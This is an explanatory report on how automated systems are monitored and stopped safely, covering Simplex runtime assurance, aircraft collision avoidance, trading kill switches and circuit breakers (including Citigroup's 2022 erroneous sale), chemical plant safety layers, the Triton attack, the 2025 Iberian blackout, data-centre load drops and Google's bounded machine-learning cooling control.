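A steering command is harder to check than a list, because nobody may know the ideal command. Simplex lets the complex controller proceed if the simple controller could still recover after the command, which is easier to check. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose normal flight software is new and highly optimised. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years, and the normal software should keep the aircraft where those older laws can still stabilise it.

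The monitor must therefore switch to the simple controller while the system is still in the recoverable region, the set of states from which that controller can recover. *Certified Control* (2021) describes the boundary of this region as the switching condition. For a car whose simple controller only brakes in a straight line, the boundary is the stopping distance, which is 35.6 metres at 15 metres per second.

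For more complicated systems, calculating the region is the difficult part. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the switching logic can only be as good as the description of the region. The simple controller takes over needlessly if engineers underestimate the region, and too late if they overestimate it. On the wet leaves from the shuttle example, braking might reach only 2 m/s², and the car would need about 64 metres to stop. Switching at 37 metres would then be too late, even if every component worked as designed.

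### Runtime assurance in aircraft

F3269 turns this design into a standard for aircraft, mainly unmanned ones. It calls the method runtime assurance because the evidence of safety comes partly from a monitor running during flight, not only from design checks. An input manager checks the incoming data, for example by rejecting a compass heading outside 0 to 360 degrees. A safety monitor compares the behaviour with the threshold, a switch selects the controller, and a recovery function keeps the aircraft safe.

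In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard, explain that the monitor and recovery function need the same level of assurance as the complex function's job would normally require. Wherever the aircraft operates, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to deal with it. Where either is missing, the designer must add it or prohibit operation. In a safety case, any remaining gaps would become limits on the operating domain.

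The standard's main example is the F-16 fighter's ground collision avoidance system, in which the pilot is the "complex function". In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground, according to Hobbs and colleagues.

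The designers of an automatic system that pulls aircraft up before they hit the ground ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. One said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots do so and lose all its protection. To find out how late the system could act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

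### Why the monitor needs its own sensors, power and code

A monitor protects against the main controller's faults only if those faults don't also disable the monitor. If each fails on one trip in 1,000 and 5 per cent of the controller's failures also disable the monitor, both fail on about one trip in 20,000, compared with one in a million if their failures were independent.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects against faults in the complex controller only if the simple controller and the decision module run correctly in every cycle. If all three share one computer, an operating system crash stops all of them. A failure in a shared power supply would do the same, so the monitor needs its own supply, and the brakes should engage if the monitor stops sending signals. Separate code also matters because two programs that use the same faulty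 distance calculation will produce the same wrong distance.

Even an independent monitor can do damage when its data are wrong. A faulty navigation unit could make the F-16's system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the system checks its supporting equipment and does not act if any of it has failed. The pilot then needs to know that the protection is gone. Failures that these checks miss stay hidden until someone tests the system or needs it.

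Shared sensors are the hardest dependence between a monitor and its system to spot, because the monitor can appear to work very well. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor for software that detects pedestrians in a simulated car's camera images. Its rule required the software to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames. In 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the software broke the rule 31 times without reporting any problem, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures.

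The monitor gave no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6 per cent of runs. At that rate, a car that makes 20 trips a day would make about five false stops a week. The ordinary runs also had clear visibility, so they provide little evidence about false alarms in rain or glare.

In one failure the monitor caught, glare hid a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor raised an alarm because the software had been tracking her and she vanished from its output. If she had stepped into the road during the glare, nothing would have vanished, so a monitor that relied on the same camera would have had no reason to raise an alarm.

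In both failures that the monitor missed, the software confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that a real pedestrian must never receive such a label. In a simulator the monitor can look up what the object really is, but on the road it would need another sensor to find out.

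## How are trading algorithms and markets stopped?

An order to sell shares passes through several computers between the algorithm that creates it and the exchange that matches it with a buyer, and most of them can stop it. Checks inside the trading firm stop single orders with little disruption. Later checks can halt all of a firm's trading, all trading in one share or the entire market, so they also affect people whose orders were fine.

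| Where | Control | What triggers it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | Price collar | A price too far from the market | Blocks the order |
| Trading firm | Value and volume limits | An order for too much money or too many shares | Blocks the order |
| Trading firm | Message limit | Too many orders, changes and cancellations | Blocks further messages |
| Trading firm | Kill switch | A person | Cancels any or all waiting orders |
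| Broker | Credit and order checks | A customer over its limit, or an order that looks like a mistake | Rejects the order |
| Exchange | Cancel-on-disconnect | A lost connection to the firm | Cancels the firm's waiting orders |
| Exchange | Kill switch | The firm's request, or its suspension | Cancels the firm's waiting orders |
| All exchanges, one share | Price band | A price too far from the recent average | Prevents trades outside the band, then pauses trading |
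| All exchanges, all shares | Market-wide halt | A large fall in a share index | Stops trading for minutes or for the day |

### Checks before an order leaves the firm

Article 15 of RTS 6, the EU and UK rules for algorithmic trading, requires firms to run pre-trade controls, which can block an order before it reaches the market. If a share trades at £10 and the price collar is 5 per cent, the firm's system rejects an order to buy at £11. A message limit prevents an algorithm stuck in a loop from flooding the exchange. Firms also need a throttle that disables a strategy after it has run a set number of times. The throttle is a latched stop, so the strategy stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

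A control can refuse an order or only warn the trader. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) calls these hard blocks and soft blocks in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). Firms must have hard blocks that the trading desk cannot override, and traders must not get round them by splitting an order into smaller ones. ESMA also strongly recommends soft blocks with lower limits. It wants a trader who overrides one to do something deliberate, such as re-entering the order's details.

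Many algorithms divide a large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and send those to the exchange over minutes or hours, to avoid moving the price. If a firm's limit is £1 million per order and an algorithm divides a mistaken £50 million order into 500 child orders of £100,000, every child order passes the check. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply limits to the parent, to each child, and to the running total of the children. The limit on the running total catches an algorithm that keeps sending child orders after it has completed the parent.

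ESMA expects firms to base their limits on quantitative data, count how often each one triggers, and revise them as markets change. Risk management and compliance staff should help set the hard blocks, because traders have an interest in loose limits.

### The firm's kill switch

Article 12 of RTS 6 requires a firm to have an emergency function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it connects to. This includes orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order.

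Because the firm can trace each order to the algorithm that placed it, it can cancel the orders of one faulty algorithm out of 40 and leave the rest in place. If it could only cancel everything, it would lose business from the 39 working algorithms, and the person operating the kill switch would have a reason to hesitate.

Cancelling orders does not close the firm's positions. Article 14 partly covers this problem by requiring the firm's continuity plans to include arrangements for managing outstanding orders and positions. The firm must also be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions. Selling everything at once could breach that requirement, so the firm has to decide how quickly to reduce its positions and who has the authority to do it.

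Stopping one half of a linked trade can create an unwanted position. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority describes such a case at Citigroup's London securities firm in May 2018. A client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank, so Citigroup was to buy and sell the same number at the day's closing price. The exchange correctly rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Citigroup's staff resubmitted part of the purchase, 2 million shares, in time for the closing auction, but didn't notice until after the auction that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The purchase pushed up the closing price, the price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

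Many firms use algorithms that another company supplies or runs. ESMA expects the trading firm to keep an "unconditional capacity" to monitor, suspend or terminate such an algorithm, without needing the supplier's consent or intervention. The firm needs its own switch at a point that every order passes through, and a way to cancel orders already at the exchange. A contract clause is not enough if the algorithm runs on the supplier's computers and the firm has to telephone a help desk to stop it. The trading firm remains fully responsible for complying with RTS 6, whoever wrote the software.

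### What brokers and exchanges can stop

Many investors are not members of an exchange and send their orders through a broker. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 makes the broker responsible for checking them. The rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires controls that reject three kinds of order:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
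- orders whose price or size is out of range, individually or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

The credit limit applies to a customer's total, so the broker must reject a $500,000 order from a customer who has used $9.6 million of a $10 million limit. The broker must also block trading in securities the customer may not trade, allow access only to people it has approved, and make sure surveillance staff receive reports of completed trades immediately.

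The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, so that a customer cannot loosen them. It may assign some regulatory checks by contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but not the financial limits. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, from the body that oversees American brokers, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for the chief executive's annual certificate.

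The controls in Rule 15c3-5 act before an order enters the market or report on trades afterwards. None of them cancels orders already waiting at the exchange, a function that Article 12 requires in Europe. The American rule was already in force in August 2012, when faulty software cost the broker Knight Capital more than $400 million in one morning.

A firm whose computers have frozen may be unable to use its own kill switch. Exchanges in the EU must therefore have one too, and can use it at the firm's request or after suspending the firm. Many exchanges also offer cancel-on-disconnect, which cancels a firm's waiting orders if its connection drops. This works like the heartbeat described in the previous section and has the same weaknesses, so a faulty algorithm that stays connected does not trigger it.

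### How Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake

Citigroup's London firm had many of these controls on 2 May 2022, a British bank holiday. That morning a trader wanted to sell European shares worth $58 million to hedge part of a client's trade. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their dollar value. Each unit was worth $7,684.40. The order system created a $444 billion basket of orders for 349 different shares in 13 countries.

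The trader did check the value before continuing. But an external price feed was unavailable, so the system multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1. The field the trader looked at showed −58,000,000, which seemed right. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value. A system that cannot find a price should leave the value blank, because a blank field would probably have prompted the trader to look elsewhere.

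At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 were hard blocks. The other 646 were soft, and the trader dismissed them all with one click on "Override soft warnings". The soft warning for baskets worth more than $100 million was at the bottom of the list, and it did not give the basket's value because market data was missing. A final pop-up gave the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

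| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order system stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| The execution system suspended them after they had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold, in parts of 283 orders | | $1.4 billion |
| Total | 349 | $444 billion |

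The hard blocks stopped any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, but none applied to the basket as a whole. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced a hard block on whole baskets in May 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that a similar block in London would have cancelled the entire basket.

The orders that got through went to an algorithm that spread the sales over the day, which limited the damage. One of its controls suspended sales of a share if the price moved by more than a set percentage after the order arrived. Staff had raised that limit from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020 because of pandemic volatility, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. At 15 per cent, the control suspended only eight orders.

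People monitoring the orders also missed chances to stop them. The team that normally watched the firm's own orders was on leave, and the team covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. The covering team was busy calling trading desks and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. A third team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email at 09:31, after the orders had gone, and followed up four hours later.

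The trader noticed the problem at 09:07, when a risk screen showed a large and growing short position (a bet on falling prices) instead of the expected long one. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders at 09:10:30. Sales had averaged about $100 million a minute, and at that pace Citigroup sold roughly $350 million of shares in those three and a half minutes.

An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, or about 3.4 per cent of the value it had sold. In May 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30 per cent discount for settling.

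The Prudential Regulation Authority also criticised how Citigroup managed and tested its limits. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in equity derivatives changed one maximum order value 985 times without the required approval. The firm had tested its systems one at a time but had never followed an order through all of them, a test that could have exposed the gaps between them.

Within eleven days of the incident, Citigroup added a $4 billion hard block for baskets in London, cut the limit for each order from $2 billion to $250 million, and returned the price control to 5 per cent. These changes would stop the same mistake. But a basket fifty times too large, at $2.9 billion, would still be under the hard block's limit, so the firm also needs soft warnings that traders read.

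ESMA's guidance on pre-trade controls came out of a 2024 review that it and national regulators carried out in response to the 2022 Nordic flash crash. Citigroup had sold some of the shares in that crash. The guidance advises traders to enter an order's details again, which would have made 646 warnings harder to dismiss. This might not have caught the error, since a trader who has confused two fields can easily do so twice. Limits on the parent order are better protection because they don't depend on the trader noticing anything.

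### Price bands for a single share

American exchanges let each share trade only within a price band. After the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, they first paused trading in a share during extraordinary volatility. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) describes how they replaced those pauses with a system called limit up-limit down, which prevents trades outside the band.

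The *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) of the LULD Plan Operating Committee, the exchanges' committee that runs the system, explains the calculation. The reference price is the average price of trades over the past five minutes. For a large company's share with a reference price of $25, the band is 5 per cent on either side, from $23.75 to $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75, the share enters a "limit state" for 15 seconds. Trading continues if someone buys at that price or the seller withdraws the offer. Otherwise it pauses for five minutes.

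| Previous closing price | Shares in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 indices, and some exchange-traded products | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

The percentages double in the last 25 minutes of the day for the first group, and for other shares priced at $3 or less.

The 15 seconds serve as a confirmation step, and most limit states clear in that time. In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about one pause for every nine limit states. The number of pauses, about 43 on an average day, was 22 per cent higher than in 2024. The committee saw no need to change the percentages.

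If the highest bid for a share is below the band while the lowest offer is inside it, sellers cannot accept the bid. The share is then in a "straddle state". Trading does not pause automatically, but the share's main exchange may pause it. More than a million straddle states occurred in 2025, and some securities spent a significant part of the day in one.

The band also moves with the average, so it stops sudden falls but not steady ones. A share that falls by 1 per cent every minute trades about 2.5 per cent below its five-minute average. The system updates the reference price only when the change would be at least 1 per cent, which can add another percentage point to the gap. The share therefore stays inside a 5 per cent band even as it loses about 45 per cent of its value in an hour.

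These bands apply only from 9:30 am to 4 pm. Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026) reports that the SEC has conditionally approved five exchanges to trade 23 hours a day, five days a week. Overnight trading makes up only about 0.9 per cent of share volume but has more than quadrupled in a year. With so few buyers and sellers, one mistaken order can move the price a long way.

On 5 August 2026 the SEC approved separate price bands for trading between 9 pm and 4 am, which the exchanges expect to start using on 6 December. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the bands are based on two prices, the official close and the last normal-sized trade by 7:45 pm. The lower limit is 20 per cent below the lower of the two, and the upper limit is 20 per cent above the higher. If a share closes at $50 and its last normal-sized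 trade by 7:45 pm is at $54, it can trade between $40 and $64.80 overnight. The band is wider for very cheap shares and for funds that multiply the movements of an index.

The overnight bands stay fixed, and reaching one does not pause trading automatically. If bad news at midnight makes the $50 share worth $30, nobody can trade it at that price before 4 am, and $40 may remain the lowest price on display. *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned* (Clancy, 2026) reports that participants at an SEC roundtable in September raised this risk of unrealistic prices. The share's main exchange can halt trading, but the halt lasts for the rest of the night. The exchanges describe the bands as temporary and plan to replace them once they have data from overnight trading.

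### Halting the whole market

American exchanges halt trading in all shares when the S&P 500 index of large companies falls far enough below its previous close. If the index closed at 5,000 the day before, the thresholds are:

| Fall | Index level | Before 3:25 pm | From 3:25 pm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4,650 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 4,350 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | 4,000 | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

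These thresholds are measured against the previous day's close, so they catch a steady decline that a moving price band misses, but only if the market as a whole falls. The percentages date from 2013. In a March 2026 filing published on govinfo, an exchange proposed moving its existing text on market-wide halts to a new rule as part of a reorganisation.

Other countries use different thresholds and procedures. On 4 March 2026 the Thai stock exchange halted trading at 12:18 pm after its index fell 8.01 per cent, and reopened for the normal afternoon session, according to MGR Online (2026). It also halted futures and options on the index and futures on single shares, so that investors could not continue selling there. The Brady inquiry had recommended this kind of coordination after the 1987 crash. The Thai exchange then asked its members not to use automated program trading for the rest of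 the day, which removed one source of rapid selling while still letting people trade.

### Do halts calm markets?

The Brady inquiry expected planned trading halts to steady a falling market. But investors who expect a halt may sell early for fear of being unable to sell later, and their sales can push the market towards the threshold that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

In Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's model, from *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), traders bring their orders forward when a halt is near, which makes prices more variable and the halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a later model that also predicts higher volatility near the threshold. Evidence from real trading is more mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that the prices of individual shares in Taiwan accelerated towards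 their upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence that prices accelerated towards the lower limit. Fear of being unable to sell should have its strongest effect near the lower limit, so the result only partly supports that explanation.

The best-known example of trading halts that seemed to make matters worse is from China in January 2016. Under a rule that took effect on 1 January, a 5 per cent move in the CSI 300 index of large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move ended trading for the day. The market closed early on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. On 7 January the index reached the 5 per cent threshold within 15 minutes of the market opening, and reached 7 per cent a couple of minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day.

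The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to do it immediately. That fits the magnet effect, but investors also sold because they were worried about China's economy and its falling currency. Shares continued to fall that month after the regulator had withdrawn the rule.

The American halts of March 2020 went better. As the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell by 7 per cent and triggered a 15-minute halt on four days. On three of them it closed even lower, and on the fourth it recovered slightly:

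| Date | Fall at the close |
|---|---|
| 9 March | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 5.2% |

The index never reached the 13 per cent threshold, though on 16 March it closed only one percentage point short of it. A strong magnet effect might have pulled it the rest of the way, although after 3:25 pm a 13 per cent fall would no longer have caused a halt. A working group of exchanges and other market firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges in the group run the system, so they were partly judging their own work.

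Neither episode shows what would have happened without a halt. Halts occur only when prices are already falling fast, so comparing those days with ordinary ones would make halts look harmful even if they helped. The wider gap between the American thresholds is still a plausible reason for the better result. Traders have less reason to rush to sell when prices must fall another six percentage points before the next halt than when a further two-point fall would close the market for the day.

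## How do industrial plants and power grids shut down safely?

A chemical plant has to get rid of heat and pressure before it is safe, so its designers install several protections that act one after another. A power grid as a whole has no safe state, because switching it off also cuts power to hospitals and water pumps. Grid protection therefore disconnects small parts and relies on the rest to keep running.

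### The layers in a chemical plant

Take a reactor that normally runs at a pressure of 8 bar (the figures are invented):

| Pressure | Layer | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Around 8 bar | Process control system | Software adjusts the feed and the cooling |
| 10 bar | Alarm | An operator finds the cause and corrects it |
| 12 bar | Safety instrumented system | The feed valve closes automatically |
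| 14 bar | Relief valve | Gas escapes through a pipe to a flare, which burns it |

A safety instrumented system consists of sensors that detect a dangerous condition, logic that decides what to do, and parts such as valves that bring the plant to a safe state, according to HSE's *Functional safety*. It acts only when the controller and the operator have both failed to keep the plant within its limits. *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems*, from the manufacturer ABB, lists two more layers of protection after the relief valve: a dike to contain spills, and the emergency services.

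The alarm is useful only if the operator has time to respond. The operator has four minutes before the automatic shutdown if the pressure rises by half a bar a minute, but only 30 seconds if a runaway reaction raises it by 4 bar a minute. Even with enough time, people miss alarms or misread them. According to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an ordinary safety alarm can reduce risk by a factor of up to 10. A company that claims a larger reduction has to treat the alarm as a safety instrumented system, which must meet stricter standards.

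A relief valve needs no sensor, software or electricity, because a spring holds it shut until the pressure is high enough to push it open. But it works only if it is in place, and on Piper Alpha the pump's relief valve had been removed for servicing.

### Why the safety system has its own sensors

Suppose the reactor's pressure control fails once in ten years. The operator misses one alarm in 10, the safety system fails one time in 100 when needed, and so does the relief valve. If these failures are independent, the frequency of a burst vessel is

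0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year

or once in a million years.

Now suppose that one pressure sensor supplies the controller, the alarm and the safety system, and that a fifth of the control failures happen because this sensor sticks at 8 bar. The controller keeps feeding the reactor, the alarm stays silent and the safety system does nothing. Only the relief valve can then prevent a burst, so bursts from this cause alone would occur 0.02 × 0.01 times a year, or once in 5,000 years, which makes a burst about 200 times more likely than without the shared sensor.

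HSE therefore tells its inspectors to look for independence between control and safety functions where reasonable, even for low-integrity safety functions. A fully separate safety system has its own sensors, computer and valves. Separation also makes maintenance easier, because engineers often adjust the control software to improve production and can do so without touching the safety logic.

Most shutdown functions also follow a rule called "de-energise to trip". For example, an electric current holds the feed valve open against a spring. To stop the feed, the safety system cuts the current and the spring closes the valve. A broken cable, a blown fuse or a failed safety computer also cuts the current, so these faults stop the plant straight away. If the valve needed current to close, a broken cable would stay hidden until someone needed to close the valve.

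A system that shuts down whenever it loses current has more false trips, since every loose connection stops production, and restarting a large plant has risks of its own. Some safety functions therefore need current to act. A system that floods a room with fire-extinguishing gas, for example, should not release it whenever the power fails, because people may be inside. Designers of such systems usually run a small current through the circuit all the time to detect a break. Cutting the current will not close a valve that has rusted open, and only a test that moves the valve will reveal this.

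### An attack on the safety controllers

Brazendale (1995) wrote that process plants had used computers for many years but had until recently kept them out of direct safety roles because of doubts about their reliability. Mechanical devices and electrical relays filled those roles. A programmable safety controller can handle more complicated logic than relays can, but someone who gets access to it can change that logic.

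In 2017, attackers gained access to the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed malicious software that researchers later named Triton. The controllers detected an internal inconsistency and shut the plant down, and people investigating the shutdown discovered the attack. If the software had not caused a fault, the attackers could have stopped the safety system from acting in an emergency, possibly without anyone in the control room noticing.

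The controllers had their own hardware and logic, separate from those of the process control system, but the attackers could reach them through the plant's computer network. Staff had also reportedly left a physical key switch in the position that allows reprogramming.

The reactor calculation assumes that layers fail by accident. An intruder who can reach both the process controller and the safety controller can disable them at the same time, so their independence depends on the network as well as the sensors. Triton is also a reason to keep the mechanical relief valve, which has no network connection.

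### Relays and load shedding

A protective relay measures the current, voltage or frequency at one point in a power grid and opens a switch when the reading crosses a limit. If a tree falls on a line, relays at both ends disconnect the line within a fraction of a second, before the current damages equipment. Engineers set the relay nearest the fault to act first and those further away to wait slightly longer, so that one fault does not black out a whole region.

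Other relays respond to a shortage of generation. European grids run at 50 hertz, or 50 cycles of the current a second. When a large power station drops out, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls. At a set frequency, perhaps 49 hertz, relays cut off a first block of customers. If the frequency keeps falling, they cut off a second block, and so on until demand matches supply. This process, called under-frequency load shedding, blacks out some neighbourhoods to keep power on for the rest.

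Generators have under-frequency relays too, because running too slowly can damage a turbine. Load shedding has to restore the balance before the frequency falls low enough for those relays to act. Otherwise the relays disconnect the generators, the shortage grows and the frequency falls faster, so the grid would collapse even though each owner's relay had worked as intended.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

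The collapse of the Spanish and Portuguese grids involved high voltage instead. Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, energy that moves back and forth in every cycle to sustain electric and magnetic fields. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs it brings the voltage down.

Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. A plant generating 100 MW might absorb 20 units, for example, but only 10 if its output fell to 50 MW, and none if it disconnected. Each drop in absorption would raise the voltage, even if it was already too high.

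In the half hour before the blackout, grid operators in Spain and France damped two episodes of oscillation, in which power and voltage swung back and forth, by reducing exports to France and reconnecting lines inside Spain. These measures also raised the voltage. Soon after 12:32, it began to rise quickly. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the briefing on the official investigation from the association of European grid operators, gives the three largest losses of generation before the collapse. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025) adds the smaller losses that came before them and the times when the links to other countries disconnected.

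| Time | What happened | Power lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Small wind and solar plants dropped out or cut their output | 208 MW |
| Same period | Net demand on local networks rose, partly because rooftop panels disconnected | 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected several plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnected | 727 MW |
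| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding started | |
| 12:33:20 | The link to Morocco opened | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France opened | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stopped | |

Generation losses up to 12:33:18 totalled 2,535 MW. Spain and Portugal then lost the rest. According to Digital Substation, 25,638 MW of demand was cut off in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, together more than twelve times the generation lost in the first 78 seconds.

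High voltage can destroy equipment, so plant owners have good reason to disconnect when it gets too high. But each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at nearby plants and pushed more of them over their limits.

Load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the blackout, because it responds to falling frequency, and the frequency fell only after the voltage had driven the generators off. Cutting off customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further. Some of the local networks it disconnected may have been supplying solar power as well as using electricity. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) reports that the expert panel wants future schemes to avoid cutting off solar generation along with the customers.

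### Which settings were wrong?

Some of the plants should have stayed connected. According to Digital Substation, at least ten of the disconnections broke the applicable rules. Some relays had limits below the legal minimum, and some acted instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. The Granada transformer disconnected because of high voltage on its 220 kV side, while the main 400 kV grid beside it was at 417.9 kV. That was within the normal range even under the stricter 420 kV limit used elsewhere in Europe.

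Even correct settings might not have been enough. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, but the rules required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The two limits had been set independently, which left almost no gap between them. The grid could therefore be within its limits while some generators were about to disconnect, as the rules allowed.

The high voltage did not count as a violation on the official scale for classifying grid incidents either. A violation has to last more than 30 seconds, and the voltage in Spain was over 10 per cent above nominal for only 16 seconds, according to the passage reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025* (2026). An operator who tracked only recorded violations would find no high-voltage violation in Spain, even on the day of the blackout.

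The grid still had spare shunt reactors, large coils that could have lowered the voltage by absorbing reactive power. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some of the rest during the oscillations, when the voltage was low. They had to reconnect it by hand and ran out of time. Several conventional power stations were also absorbing less reactive power than they should have been.

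People argued afterwards about whether solar power was to blame. One theory was that the grid had too little inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to keep turning at the same speed. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that much more inertia would still not have kept the grid in step with its neighbours. Wind and solar plants could have helped control the voltage, but the rules did not require them to. The Spanish grid operator had noticed this gap and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change.

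The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of equipment able to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The panel made non-binding recommendations to switch shunt reactors automatically, check the relay settings at generators, lower Spain's voltage limit to the European one, and investigate every unexpected disconnection on an ordinary day. Such investigations are cheap and could reveal a badly set relay while the rest of the grid can still cope with it.

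Restarting took much longer than stopping. Most power stations need electricity to start. After a blackout, a few stations with their own supply have to start first and restore the grid around them, a process called a black start. Several black starts in Spain failed, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Telephone connections to some generators and local network companies also failed. Spain's transmission grid was fully working again at about 4 am the next day.

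### When the customers disconnect

Large customers also have protective relays. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025) what happened on 10 July 2024 when a device that protects a 230 kV line from lightning failed. This happened in Dominion's utility area in northern Virginia, which has a very high concentration of data centres.

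The line's relays disconnected it correctly. They then reconnected it several times, because most faults on overhead lines, such as a branch touching a wire, clear by themselves. This fault didn't clear, so the voltage dipped six times within 82 seconds, with the longest dip lasting 66 milliseconds.

About 1,500 MW of data-centre demand disappeared from the grid. The utility had not disconnected the data centres; their own equipment had switched them to batteries and generators. Many data centres count disturbances, and after three within a minute they switch to backup power and stay there until someone reconnects them by hand. The first three voltage dips came within 16 seconds, and about 1,260 MW dropped off at the third. This was a latched stop, and most of the demand stayed off the grid for hours.

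A sudden loss of demand raises both frequency and voltage. In 2024 both stayed within manageable limits, though operators had to bring the voltage down. By 2026 the events were larger. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, reports that a single line fault in Northern Virginia on 22 July 2026 led to the loss of about 3,800 MW. The data centres disconnected in two waves. Losing the first 2,970 MW raised the voltage, which triggered the second wave. PJM had the grid back within its limits in nine minutes, but the second wave spread in much the same way as the disconnections in Spain.

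A sensitive setting makes sense for the owner of a data centre, because switching to batteries costs almost nothing and an interruption can cost a great deal. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), Shalin Savalia, who works on data centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues that the trouble came from companies copying the same design from site to site, so that thousands of devices with nearly the same settings act at nearly the same moment. He wants data centres to stop using the counting schemes and share their settings with grid planners, and utilities to publish how their lines reconnect.

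This is a reasonable bargain, since each side sets its relays without seeing the other's settings. It may soon become mandatory. Six days before the 2026 event, the American energy regulator ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for such loads, with the first due by the end of the year. Requirements to stay connected through short dips should follow in 2027.

### Letting AI control the equipment

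Google has let machine learning software control the cooling in some of its data centres since 2018. According to Google, the software reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts how different settings would affect energy use, and picks the best ones that meet a set of safety limits. It discards settings whose effects it cannot predict confidently. The building's ordinary control system checks the chosen settings against its own limits before applying them.

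The operators limited the software to a narrower range than the equipment could handle, which gave up some of the possible savings. Google still reported energy savings of about 30 per cent in the early months. If something goes wrong or an operator takes over, control returns to the fixed rules that ran the cooling before. This arrangement resembles the Simplex architecture.

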